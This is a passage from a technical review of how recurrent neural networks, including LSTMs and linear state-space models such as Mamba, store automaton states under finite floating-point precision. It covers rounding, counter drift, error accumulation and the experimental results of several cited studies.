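| First stored significand digit | 0.65 |
| Last exponent digit | 1.8 |
| First exponent digit | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Sign | −0.9 |

A bit flip is a small perturbation only if it affects a low-order bit of the significand. If a saturated unit's activation has rounded to exactly 1, flipping its highest exponent bit changes it to infinity. Flipping a sign bit can move the hidden state into the region that represents another automaton state, and the network's contracting dynamics then keep it there. A network that fails after one of these larger changes may still be robust to rounding errors.

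Van Rossem and Saxe, Oliva and Lago-Fernández, and Pert and colleagues did not run these digit-level tests on their trained networks. Carrasco and colleagues limited the number of digits, but in hand-built networks. Quantization, which converts a network to low-precision numbers to save memory and time, provides indirect evidence about how many digits trained networks need. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, cite growing evidence that networks with 4-bit weights or fixed-point arithmetic can perform competitively. Nowak and colleagues add that integer arithmetic has worked well for both running and training recurrent networks. Many practical tasks therefore need far fewer digits than float32 provides. But a network can score well on average and still occasionally enter a wrong state, and a network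 trained at low precision may have learned a different solution from one trained in float32.

### A stack packed into one number

The proofs that recurrent networks are Turing-complete contain the clearest example of a computation carried by digits. One construction, by Hava Siegelmann, stores a whole stack in a single number $g$ between 0 and 1. A stack is a list from which a program can remove only the most recently added item. To push a 0 onto the stack, the network computes

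$$g \leftarrow \frac g4+\frac14,$$

and to push a 1 it adds 3/4 instead of 1/4. If the empty stack is $g=0$, pushing three zeros gives 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.328125. In binary these are 0.01, 0.0101 and 0.010101. Each push moves the existing digits two places to the right and writes two new ones at the front. Removing an item reverses the operation, by computing $4g-1$ for a 0 or $4g-3$ for a 1.

Weiss and colleagues estimate that float32 allows roughly 15 pushes of a 0 before it runs out of precision. A direct calculation gives 12 if the result is rounded to the nearest float32 number after every push. The code for 13 zeros needs 25 significant binary digits, so float32 rounds it back to the code for 12. After 13 ones, $g$ rounds to exactly 1. Removing items then no longer changes $g$, because $4\times1-3=1$, and the stack appears to hold an endless supply of ones.

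The stack is fragile even before it is full, because removing an item multiplies any error in $g$ by 4. Twelve removals multiply the error by $4^{12} = 2^{24}$, or about 17 million. Neighbouring float32 numbers just below 1 differ by $2^{-24}$, so an error of that size grows to 1, the whole range of $g$. The network cannot shrink these errors, because it has to amplify small differences in $g$ to recover old items from the low digits.

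A network could store 12 symbols without such precision by using twelve saturated units, each holding one symbol with a wide margin for error. The packed stack matters to the theory because, in exact arithmetic, one number can hold a stack of any depth.

### Counting with a memory cell

A counter is less fragile than a packed stack, but it does not correct its errors either. Weiss and colleagues studied the languages $a^nb^n$ and $a^nb^nc^n$, in which each letter must occur the same number of times. An LSTM can recognise them by counting in its memory cell $c_t$, which it updates by

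$$c_t=f_tc_{t-1}+i_t\tilde c_t.$$

The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change $\tilde c_t$ lies between −1 and 1. When both gates are saturated at 1 and the proposed change is +1 or −1, the cell counts up or down by one. This solution is relatively easy to reach and maintain because all three values are at their extremes.

ReLU networks can also count, using one unit to add up the increments and another to add up the decrements. A GRU cannot count this way because its update takes a weighted average of the old state and a new value between −1 and 1, so the state never leaves that range. To count inside the range, it would need gates at precise intermediate values. Similarly, a simple tanh network can make each step small enough for the counts seen in training, but larger counts fall on the flat part of the tanh curve.

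Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with 10 hidden dimensions on $a^nb^n$ with $n$ up to 100 and on $a^nb^nc^n$ with $n$ up to 50. On $a^nb^n$, the LSTM worked up to $n=256$, beyond which it rejected the correct string and accepted one with an extra $b$. The GRU began accepting strings with an extra $b$ once $n$ exceeded 38, well within its training range. On random test strings with equal or nearly equal letter counts, the LSTM scored 100% on $a^nb^n$ and 98.6% on $a^nb^nc^n$, while the GRU scored about 87% on each.

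Weiss and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to gates that were not fully saturated, so that the cell might, for example, count up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. A mismatch of only 0.002 per letter would add up to half a count by $n=256$. Float32 numbers between 128 and 256 are about 0.000015 apart, so rounding the stored count during 512 updates could shift it by at most 0.004, which is too little to explain the failure. The mismatch would cause the same failure in exact arithmetic.

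The forget gate has to be more accurate still. If it falls short of 1 by a small $\epsilon$, counting up $n$ times and down $n$ times leaves an error of roughly $n^2\epsilon$. To keep this below half a count at $n=256$, $\epsilon$ must be less than about 0.000008. Coarser arithmetic could help here. A gate with a pre-activation of 10 is 0.99995 in float32, which leaves an error of about three counts, but it rounds to exactly 1 in bfloat16. The cell itself would still need a more precise format, because a bfloat16 counter stops at 256.

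An LSTM in a fixed numerical format has finitely many hidden states, so it cannot count without bound, although Weiss and colleagues describe LSTM counting as unbounded even at finite precision. In float32, adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives $2^{24}$ again, so a counter that moves in steps of 1 stops at about 16.8 million. The ReLU version stores the count as the difference between two totals that never decrease, so on some strings it reaches this limit sooner, and it can do so even if the count never exceeds 1. Both limits are far beyond the string lengths in the experiments, where inaccurate gates caused errors much earlier.

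### Counts that the decoder cannot separate

An LSTM can keep an accurate count and still give the wrong answer, because its output layer does not see the memory cell directly. It sees the hidden state

$$h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t),$$

where $o_t$ is another gate. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, argue that the tanh function eventually makes successive counts so similar that the output layer cannot tell them apart.

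This does little harm to a well-balanced counter. A string in $a^nb^n$ ends with a count near zero, where the tanh curve is steep, so an extra letter clearly changes the output. The problem appears when the counter drifts, for example if each $a$ adds 0.99 and each $b$ subtracts 0.98. After 1,100 $a$'s and 1,100 $b$'s the cell holds 11, and one more $b$ lowers it to 10.02. In float32, tanh of both numbers is exactly 1, so no output layer can distinguish the two strings. In bfloat16 the same thing happens after about 450 of each letter.

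Dave and colleagues point out that saturating the hidden state also has a benefit. The gates, like the output layer, take the hidden state as input, so a saturated value keeps them steady and makes the counter's steps more consistent. But the output layer needs a value that changes clearly with the count.

Dave and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols, with 10 random starts for each setting. They varied how closely the incorrect strings resembled correct ones. The table shows mean accuracy on $a^nb^nc^n$. The second-order network multiplies state and input units, as Omlin and Giles's network does.

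| Incorrect strings | LSTM, fully trained | LSTM, only output layer trained | Second-order network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 93.1% | 99.3% |
| Within a limited number of edits of a correct string | 90.2% | 78.6% | 97.3% |
| Almost the same structure as a correct string | 74.4% | 74.5% | 82.1% |

An LSTM with random recurrent weights scored 93% when the incorrect strings were random, so a high score on that test is weak evidence of counting. On the hardest strings, training the recurrent weights did not improve scores on average, although the best fully trained LSTM scored 87.5%.

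The networks often failed to learn a reliable counter, but these results do not show that numerical precision was the cause, because Dave and colleagues did not vary it. They also found LSTMs whose memory cell lost its count when the network read a closing bracket in a bracket-matching task. A more precise hidden state would not recover that count. One could separate the two explanations by computing the final tanh in a more precise format or by training a new output layer on the memory cell, since either change could restore accuracy only if the cell still held the count.

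### Equal formulas with different results

In exact arithmetic, the grouping of terms does not affect their sum. Rounding breaks this associative rule, as in the example from Nowak and colleagues where $(1+2^{24})-2^{24}$ gives 0 in float32. Rounding also breaks the distributive rule $a(b+c)=ab+ac$. The associativity of matrix multiplication depends on that rule, so $(AB)C$ and $A(BC)$ can also differ.

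Software often regroups a recurrent network's floating-point operations to run faster, which can change how the results are rounded. Nowak and colleagues give two conditions under which a computed network is a well-defined recurrence. The order of operations within each update must be fixed, and the computer must complete one update before it starts the next. Modern hardware and compilers can violate both conditions, and the order may vary between runs of the same program. In that case, the hidden state is not a fixed function of the previous state and the input symbol, so the automaton that describes the network bit by bit is not fixed either.

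Nowak and colleagues object to analyses that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers with a small error, because errors can grow without limit on long strings. The objection is fair for the packed stack and drifting counters, but it does not apply to the saturated parity network with $H=10$, whose error bound holds for strings of any length and for any order of summation.

A discrete answer can also be correct when the numbers used to compute it are no longer accurate. Netay's software stores each number with an estimate of how many of its significand digits are still exact. In one test, a feedforward network, which has no recurrence, learned to classify images of handwritten digits in batches of 60. For some batches, the software estimated that no digits were exact in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In two of these batches, the network still classified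 56 and 51 of the 60 images correctly. The same method could show which digits of a recurrent network's hidden state are still meaningful after many steps.

### Rounding as a nonlinearity

The lost 1 in the example above can be useful. Float32 numbers just above $2^{24}$ are 2 apart, so adding $2^{24}$ to a small positive number and subtracting it again rounds the number to an even integer. With $2^{23}$, the same trick rounds to the nearest integer. Using these two operations, we can build a parity network that contains only additions and subtractions. Let $s=h+x$ be the sum of the old parity and the new symbol, and compute

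$$r=\big((s-0.25)+2^{24}\big)-2^{24},$$
$$h'=\big((s-r)+2^{23}\big)-2^{23}.$$

| $s$ | $r$ in float32 | $h'$ in float32 | $h'$ in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

In float32, $h'$ is the XOR of the old parity and the symbol, so the network is correct on strings of any length. The second line rounds the result to an integer, which removes any error in $h$ smaller than 0.25. In exact arithmetic, the large numbers cancel and $h'$ is 0.25 for every input. Float64 has enough digits to give the same result, and a compiler that simplified the formula would also produce it.

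A network can be very robust to errors in its hidden state $h$ and still depend completely on the number format. Running the network at higher precision would reveal this dependence, but randomizing the low digits of $h$ would not.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a far more general result for feedforward networks in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. For any function, some floating-point network exactly reproduces the function's rounded outputs for every floating-point input between −1 and 1. This holds even with the identity activation, which passes each value on unchanged. In exact arithmetic, such a network could only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it had.

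"Robust" in the title refers to changes in the input. For a range of inputs, a standard method that tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each unit gives the exact minimum and maximum of the rounded function. The proof assumes a particular order of addition and rounding rule, so it does not guarantee that the network works under different arithmetic.

*Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto, 2023) gives a related result that also covers recurrent networks. It translates a floating-point network into true-or-false variables, each with a logical rule that gives its next value. For a fixed number format and fixed limits on the activation functions, the size of the rules grows only in proportion to the number of units and connections. Such rules can also be translated into a network, which can again use the identity activation.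 In this model, the network receives its whole input at the start rather than one symbol at a time.

These rules reproduce the original computation, including its rounding errors. They do not show that the network has learned a simple algorithm, and neither does the fact that a finite automaton can describe any digital network.

Integer arithmetic can introduce a nonlinearity because many quantized networks clamp results to a fixed range, such as −127 to 127. Nowak and colleagues show that subtracting 127, clamping and adding 127 back has the same effect as a ReLU. An input of −5 becomes −132, then −127 after clamping, then 0, while an input of 5 comes back as 5. A recurrence with linear equations can therefore simulate any finite automaton if the software clamps at the right points. Quantizing a network may change what it can compute, as well as making its numbers less accurate.

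In a state-space model, each hidden value follows an update of the form $z'=az+b$, where $a$ and $b$ may depend on the input. Nowak and colleagues prove that if $a$ is never negative and the order of operations is fixed, such a model cannot compute parity in floating-point arithmetic for strings of every length. The update never reverses the order of two numbers, even after rounding. If the model keeps reading 1s, each value in the first layer therefore moves in one direction until it stops, and the values in later layers then settle too. The output then stops changing, although the parity changes with every 1.

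Unsigned 8-bit integers remove the obstacle because they wrap around from 255 to 0. Adding 128 for each 1 makes the value alternate between 0 and 128. The formula is the same, and only the overflow rule has changed.

### What training finds

The theorems by Hwang, Ahvonen and Nowak and their colleagues show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, differentiates the written formula and ignores rounding. In the formula for the parity network made of additions and subtractions, the terms cancel, so $h'$ does not depend on $h$ or $x$. The computed gradient is therefore zero, which gives gradient descent no direction in which to improve.

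OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network that learned to use a nonlinearity in floating-point arithmetic. The network had three linear layers and no activation function, and was trained to recognise handwritten digits. Its internal values were scaled down to around $10^{-38}$, close to the smallest normal float32 number. The software replaced many results below that number with zero, an effect called underflow, which acts as a nonlinearity.

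With backpropagation, the network reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on new ones. OpenAI then used evolution strategies, which estimates gradients by running many slightly altered copies of the network, so that underflow affects the estimates. Accuracy rose to more than 99% on the training images and 96.7% on new ones. The improvement also depended on the scaling, which kept the values near the underflow limit. The article suggests recurrent networks as a next step but reports no experiment with them.

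The gradients a computer calculates for a network need not match the function the network computes, even when all its outputs are correct. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) proved in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* that a floating-point network can reproduce almost any chosen function while its computed gradients with respect to the input take almost any chosen values, including zero everywhere.

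Weiss and colleagues consider it unlikely that backpropagation would find carefully arranged constructions such as the packed stack. The reasons above support that view for solutions that need particular rounding errors, but they do not prove that training never finds one. Training does produce networks that depend on precise values without such constructions. In the LSTM that worked up to $n=256$, the upward and downward steps had to be almost equal in size, and training made them close enough only for the training strings and some longer ones.

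## Error accumulation in linear recurrent networks

An LSTM's counter can drift because nothing pulls an inexact count back to a whole number. A large family of newer recurrent networks has the same weakness in everything it stores. These networks apply no tanh, ReLU or other nonlinear function between one hidden state and the next:

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t).$$

The symbol $x_t$ determines the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$, so the update is affine for a given symbol. Linear recurrent networks include state-space models such as Mamba and linear-attention models such as DeltaNet. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains that DeltaNet's matrix rescales the hidden state along one direction and leaves the other directions unchanged.

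Leaving out the nonlinear function makes training faster. Two affine updates in a row amount to one, so a computer can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the string's length (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, 2026), so a string of 1,000 symbols takes about 10 rounds instead of 1,000 steps.

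An affine recurrence can still represent some automata exactly. It can track parity with a single number that starts at 1 for "even", changes sign when the input symbol is 1 and stays the same when the symbol is 0. To count modulo 3, the network can rotate a point around a circle by 120 degrees for each input symbol 1.

### Why an affine update cannot repair an error

Suppose the parity network stores "even" as 1 and "odd" as −1. The symbol 0 must leave both values unchanged. If the update for 0 is $ah+b$, then

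$$a+b=1, \qquad -a+b=-1,$$

and the only solution is $a=1$, $b=0$. A value that has slipped from 1 to 0.9 therefore stays at 0.9. The memory $\tanh(4h)$ shrinks errors because its curve is nearly flat at both stored values. A straight line has the same slope everywhere. If it shrinks errors around the two values, it also moves the values towards each other.

A single error of 0.1 does not affect this network's answer, because the sign stays correct whatever input follows. But repeated errors can add up. If every 0 adds 0.001, the value for "odd" rises from −1 to 0 after 1,000 zeros, and its sign no longer gives the parity.

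Chung, Choi and Kim, in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove the same result for any number of states and dimensions. Let $c_q$ be the hidden vector for automaton state $q$. Take a string $s$ that returns the automaton to its starting state from every state, such as 11 for parity. The combined update for the whole string is affine, $F_s(h)=A_sh+b_s$, and must map every $c_q$ to itself. For any two states $q$ and $r$, subtracting the two equations gives

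$$A_s(c_q-c_r)=F_s(c_q)-F_s(c_r)=c_q-c_r.$$

So $A_s$ leaves every difference between state vectors unchanged, and also every combination of such differences. If an error $\delta$ lies in these directions, then

$$F_s(c_q+\delta)=c_q+\delta,$$

and the error is still there, at full size, when the string ends.

The theorem does not cover errors in other directions, which an affine network can shrink. It also applies only if some string preserves every state. A symbol that resets the automaton to a fixed state can have $A=0$, which erases all earlier errors, so a task with frequent resets is much easier for these networks. If several hidden vectors represent the same automaton state, the proof can use their averages, as long as the update preserves each group of vectors and the averages differ.

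### Shrinking everything makes matters worse

A network could try to limit errors by making its whole hidden state shrink slightly at every step. Mohri (2026), in *Rational Transductors*, gives a bound for this case. If the learned matrix shrinks every vector by at least a factor $\gamma<1$ and differs from the correct matrix by at most $\epsilon$, the error in the hidden state never exceeds

$$\frac{\epsilon C}{1-\gamma},$$

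where $C$ is the largest size of the correct state.

This bound does not help with parity. The correct update preserves lengths, so a matrix that shrinks every vector by a factor of $\gamma$ must differ from it by at least $1-\gamma$. The bound is then at least $C$, which is as large as the stored state. Mohri notes that parity and modular counting require $\gamma=1$, where the bound becomes infinite and errors can grow linearly with the number of steps.

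For example, suppose that the parity network multiplies its value by 0.99 at every step and that each step adds an error of up to 0.001. The accumulated error can never exceed 0.1. But the correct value also shrinks towards zero, and after about 240 steps the error can be as large as the correct value. Without the shrinking, this could not happen before 1,000 steps.

*State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) reports a similar difference in trained networks. After training on strings of 16 symbols, networks that could represent the transitions exactly stayed above 96% accuracy up to length 64. Accuracy at that length fell to between 48% and 93% for a group that included Mamba, other networks with gradual shrinking, and a transformer.

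### Spread and separation

Errors that the network does not remove add up. Suppose the network repeats a string that should leave the state unchanged, and let $\eta_j$ be the error that repetition $j$ adds in the directions separating the states. The total error in those directions after $t$ repetitions is

$$e(t)=e(0)+\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\eta_j.$$

To measure how close a trained network is to confusing its states, Chung and colleagues run it on many strings and group the hidden vectors at each step by the correct automaton state. They then compare two distances, both measured after the output layer's weights. The spread $R(t)$ is the average distance of a vector from the mean of its group. The separation $M(t)$ is the smallest distance between two group means. Their ratio is

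$$q(t)=\frac{R(t)}{M(t)}.$$

If $q$ is below one half, a vector at the average distance from its own group's mean is still closer to that mean than to any other. If the separation stays constant and the errors have a steady average $\bar\eta$, the ratio reaches one half after about

$$T_{\text{cross}}\approx\frac{M}{2\,\lVert W_{\text{out}}\bar\eta\rVert}$$

steps, where $W_{\text{out}}$ contains the output weights. In the parity example, the states are 2 apart and each 0 adds 0.001, which gives 1,000 steps, as before.

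The ratio $q$ may not detect a failure in which all the vectors for a state drift together out of the region that the output layer assigns to that state. $R$ measures distance from the current mean, so this shared drift does not raise $q$.

### Tests on trained networks

Chung and colleagues trained 11 kinds of affine network and two kinds whose update depends nonlinearly on the hidden state. The tasks were parity, counting modulo 6, and tracking the order of three objects as each symbol rearranges them. The third task has six states, and its result depends on the order of the symbols.

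The training strings gradually increased in length from 2 to 60. The tests used lengths from 100 to 1,000, with 2,000 new strings at each length. The table gives the greatest length at which accuracy was at least 90%, for networks with one and two recurrent layers. Each entry is the best of 81 runs with different settings and random starts. A dash means that no run learned the training lengths, and 60 means that at least one network learned them but none reached 90% accuracy at any test length.

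| Network | Update | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh RNN | state-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | state-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Token-gated RNN | affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Negative Mamba | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
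| AUSSM | affine | 1,000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
| Mamba | affine | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |

The two gated RNNs differ mainly in what controls their gates. In the token-gated network, the gate depends only on the input symbol, so the update is still affine. In the state-gated network, the gate also depends on the hidden state. This change alone let the network reach length 1,000 on every task.

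The state-dependent networks were also more consistent. With their best settings, they reached 1,000 from all three random starts on every task. The two-layer token-gated network reached 1,000 on the three-object task in its best run, but averaged 467.

On the three-object task, networks reached length 1,000 with many kinds of nonlinearity, including ReLU, taking the larger or smaller of two values in each unit, and sorting units in pairs. Rescaling the whole hidden vector to a fixed norm did not work, nor did layer normalisation, which standardises the vector's mean and variance. Both can correct the size of the hidden state but have little effect on an error in its direction. A nonlinear update makes correction possible but does not guarantee it, as the hand-built ReLU parity network showed.

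### What happened to an added error

Chung and colleagues also perturbed the one-layer networks trained on the three-object task. At step 20 they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the hidden state, then compared this run with an unperturbed run on the same string.

Both trained networks removed almost all of the error. In the tanh network, the median error fell to about 0.000005 of its original size. The noise was about 0.01 per unit, so the remaining difference was roughly 0.00000005, close to the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers just below 1. In the state-gated network, the remaining fraction was about 0.00004.

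The affine networks retained part of the error. In Mamba, 26% remained at step 60, and in Negative Mamba, 47% remained at step 100. Their updates shrink the whole hidden state, including the differences between states, so the decrease in error is not correction. In Gated DeltaProduct, the error fell only to 44%.

In the token-gated network, the error grew by a factor of about 400 billion by step 500, but the network still passed the accuracy test at that length. The distances between its states also grew, so the error rose much more slowly relative to those distances. Because floating-point precision is relative, this growth does not by itself exhaust the precision, but the values would eventually overflow. The error grew by about 5.7% per step, and at that rate a value of 1 would exceed the largest float32 number after about 1,600 steps.

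### Does the ratio predict failure?

In both state-dependent networks, $q$ stayed below one half throughout. In Mamba and the related Mamba-3, $q$ was above one half from the start of the longer tests. In Negative Mamba and the token-gated network, $q$ started below one half and crossed it before accuracy fell below 90%. At first, most of the spread in these two networks lay in directions that do not separate the states. Near the point of failure, the spread in the separating directions became larger.

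Across 107 affine and other runs on the three-object task in which $q$ crossed one half, the crossing time correlated with the greatest length passed ($r=0.87$ on logarithmic scales). The networks usually failed later than this crossing, when $q$ was about 1. One half is a cautious limit because an error causes a wrong answer only if it points towards another state.

This supports the explanation but is not a prediction from the weights. Both measurements come from running the trained network on long strings, and accuracy is bound to fall when the groups of vectors overlap. Chung and colleagues point out that they cannot recover the average error $\bar\eta$ from a trained network, so they did not test the formula for $T_{\text{cross}}$ directly.

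Parity is the main exception to the poor results for affine networks. On each 1, the network reverses the sign of its stored value and of any error in it, so errors from different parts of the string often cancel. Parity also leaves the most room for error because it has only two states. With $k$ states spaced evenly around a circle, the network can tolerate an angle error of up to $180/k$ degrees, which is 90 degrees for two states and 30 degrees for six. A high score on parity alone is therefore weak evidence that a network corrects errors.

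### An additive term that hides the right automaton

The theorem explains why errors persist, but not how large they are. *The Automaton Underneath* (Howe, 2026) found that most of the harmful error in one kind of affine network comes from the additive term $b(x_t)$.

Howe's networks have 112 hidden units. For each symbol, they multiply the hidden state by a few reflections, $I-2uu^\top$, each of which reverses the vector's component along a learned direction $u$. They then add $b(x_t)$. Reflections preserve lengths and distances, so without the additive term an error keeps its original size.

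In most of the tasks, the networks had to track one object's position as the symbols rearranged four or five objects. Swapping two objects takes at least one reflection, moving four in a cycle takes at least three, and moving five in a cycle takes at least four. Networks with fewer reflections per symbol than the task required failed even at the training length.

Howe trained five networks in each condition on strings of 32 symbols. All the conditions in the table reached a median accuracy of 100% at position 32. The table shows the results at position 512.

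| Task | Reflections per symbol | Accuracy with $b$ | Accuracy trained without $b$ | Accuracy with $b$ set to zero after training | Networks restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Four objects | 3 | 26% | 100% | 99% | 4 of 5 |
| Five objects, even rearrangements only | 4 | 22% | 100% | 100% | 4 of 5 |
| Five objects, all rearrangements | 4 | 20% | 100% | 99% | 5 of 5 |
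| Counting modulo 3 | 2 | 33% | 34% | 34% | 2 of 5 |

With the additive term, accuracy fell to about chance. Networks trained without it tracked correctly at 16 times the training length on the first four tasks. Setting the term to zero after training, without retraining, also gave correct tracking in 18 of 20 networks on those tasks. The reflections in those 18 networks already followed the right automaton, and the additive term caused the errors.

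Before the main experiments, Howe recorded a prediction that the networks used the additive term to fit their training strings, and that removing it would therefore ruin accuracy even at length 32. Removing the term did not ruin accuracy at that length in any of the 49 networks that had learned the training length.

### How the term causes drift

Shakerinava and colleagues show that two opposite rotations about different centres combine into a shift, which helps explain why such a term is harmful. The simplest example uses reflections on a line. The update $-h$ reflects a value about 0, and $-h+0.02$ reflects it about 0.01. Applying the first and then the second gives $h+0.02$. Repeating either update alone keeps the value bounded, but repeating the pair adds 0.02 each time.

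Howe also tested whether a correct network stays correct when trained. He built exact solutions for parity and the full five-object task by hand, with the additive term set to zero, and then trained them as usual. The term grew steadily, and accuracy at position 512 fell to 50% on parity and 23% on the five-object task. Setting the term back to zero restored accuracy to 100%. Networks without the term stayed at 100% throughout training.

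He thinks the training loss rewards more confident answers, which need larger outputs. The additive term can lengthen the hidden state, which reflections cannot do. The resulting drift is harmless over 32 symbols, so the training strings do not penalise it.

### Where the result does not apply

Counting modulo 3 did not follow the pattern. Even without the additive term, median accuracy at position 512 was 34% with two reflections per symbol and 0% with four, although some networks were perfect. An accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing, which suggests a consistent rotation error. A constant error of about 0.12 to 0.35 degrees per symbol would put every answer in the wrong third of the circle by position 512. Howe leaves open why the other tasks did not have this problem.

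Removing the term after training also worked less well when the network had more reflections than it needed, restoring only one or two of five networks on parity.

Results for other architectures are mixed. Shakerinava and colleagues compared AUSSM, which rotates its hidden values, with a simpler version without an additive term or adjustable step size. On parity, the full version worked on longer strings with one layer (up to length 1,000, against 160), but the simpler version did better with two (1,000 against 200). AUSSM also learned the three-object task if it started close enough to a correct solution, and then worked on strings at least four times as long as those in training.

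PD-SSM, the architecture in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025), keeps an additive term. Howe cites PD-SSM's exact results on rearrangements of five objects as a counterexample to any general rule. In a language model, the additive term also carries the content of the text, so Howe does not recommend deleting it there, but he proposes setting it to zero as a quick test for a hidden automaton.

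### Why a network without correction can last so long

Howe's results are compatible with the theorem of Chung and colleagues. His networks without the additive term cannot correct errors in the directions that separate their states, but they add so little error at each step that they still work at length 512. Deleting the additive term reduces the error per step in the formula for $T_{\text{cross}}$ and leaves the separation largely intact.

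Orthogonal networks, whose matrices preserve the lengths of vectors, keep old information at full strength and therefore also keep old errors. *Robust Reasoning as a Symmetry-Protected Topological Phase* (2026) measured how strongly the hidden state of such a network depends on its starting value and found that the dependence stayed at about 1 over time. Lee (2026), in *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking*, notes that this network was reported to track rearrangements of ten objects perfectly on sequences of length 5,000 after training on lengths up to 50.

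How many steps such a network stays correct depends on the size of the errors and on whether they point the same way. Steady errors add up in proportion to the number of steps $n$. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. The table shows how many steps the total takes to reach 1, the tolerance of the parity network with states at 1 and −1.

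| Error per step | All errors in the same direction | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.00000006 | 17 million | 280 trillion |

The error in the last row is the size of float32 rounding near 1. The figures for random errors are typical values, and some runs would fail earlier.

In this example, a successful test at length 512 rules out steady errors above about 0.002 per step. A network with a steady error of 0.001 would pass the test and then fail at length 1,000. Howe calls the learned automaton exact, but accuracy at length 512 cannot show that the weights are exact.

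Whether errors add up or partly cancel can depend on the test strings. Suppose the parity network adds an error of 0.01 on every 0 and makes no error on a 1. On a string of zeros, it fails after 100 steps, when the error reaches 1. On random strings, each 1 reverses the sign of the accumulated error, so the errors partly cancel. The typical error after $n$ symbols is $0.01\sqrt n$, which reaches 1 after about 10,000 symbols. Testing on random strings would make the network seem to last about 100 times as long as it does in the worst case.

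### Rounding errors and rounded weights

Hallman (2021), in *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums*, explains that the classical worst-case bound on the rounding error in a sum of $n$ numbers grows in proportion to $nu$, where $u$ is the unit roundoff, while a long-standing rule of thumb gives $\sqrt n\,u$. The rule is reliable for stochastic rounding, in which the computer rounds up or down at random so that the average is correct, but it is only a rule of thumb for ordinary rounding.

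Hardware may have only a few random bits for stochastic rounding. According to *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024), the error bound after $n$ operations then has a random part that grows with $\sqrt n$ and a steady part that starts smaller but grows with $n$. If we ignore constants, the steady part overtakes the random part after $4^r$ operations with $r$ random bits, or about 65,000 operations with 8 bits. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) also gives bounds that allow for systematic bias in rounding errors.

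Rounding the weights is more dangerous for these networks because it creates the same error every time a symbol occurs. We can calculate the effect for the network that counts modulo 3, which rotates a point by 120 degrees. This rotation uses the numbers −0.5 and 0.8660254…, only the first of which can be stored exactly in every format; the second is always rounded. The table assumes that all other arithmetic is exact and that the input contains only 1s. The count is wrong once the point is more than 60 degrees from its correct position.

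| Format of the stored weight | Angle error per rotation | Rotations until the count is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.033° | about 1,800 |
| float16 | 0.0053° | about 11,300 |
| float32 | 0.00000045° | about 130 million |

Converting this network from float32 to bfloat16 would not affect its results on short tests but would make it fail on longer ones. The saturated parity network with $H=10$ tolerates the same conversion at every length. Both results are calculations for hand-built networks.

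Mohri provides a rare observation of rounding error in a trained network, which combines a transformer with a linear recurrence whose matrices only rotate the hidden state. Trained to count modulo 5 on strings of 40 symbols, the network was more than 99% accurate at length 1,000. Mohri reports that near that length, float32 rounding made the norms of the hidden vectors drift slightly from their correct values, and that switching to float64 removed the drift. By a rough estimate, rounding alone would move the hidden state by no more than about 0.001 in 1,000 steps, far too little to confuse five well-separated states.

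### Adding correction back

Lower precision can occasionally help an affine network. Suppose the parity network adds an error of 0.001 to its state every time it reads a 0. In float32, it fails after about 1,000 zeros. In bfloat16, 1.001 rounds to 1 and −0.999 rounds to −1, so rounding removes the error at every step and the network is correct on strings of any length. The theorem does not apply here because rounding makes the update nonlinear.

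A designer can use the same idea deliberately by moving the hidden state to the nearest valid state. Lee tested a network that does this on a 36-state task in which the symbols rearrange two separate sets of three objects. After training on strings of 8 symbols, the network gave the right final state for all 250 test strings of 1,048,576 symbols.

The result depended on a sharp choice of the nearest state. Lee also tested softer versions that blend several states, with a temperature that controls the amount of blending. At lengths of 2,048 and 8,192, accuracy was 100% at a temperature of 0.25 but 4% at 0.5, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing.

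Lee does not report how the network represents its hidden state, so it is unclear how much of its stability comes from projection during the run and how much from the final readout. The training also used extra information about what each symbol does and how many times it must be repeated to cancel out. The experiment therefore shows that a network with this design can stay correct for a million symbols, but not that ordinary training would discover the correction.

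## Extracting the algorithm and checking that the network follows it

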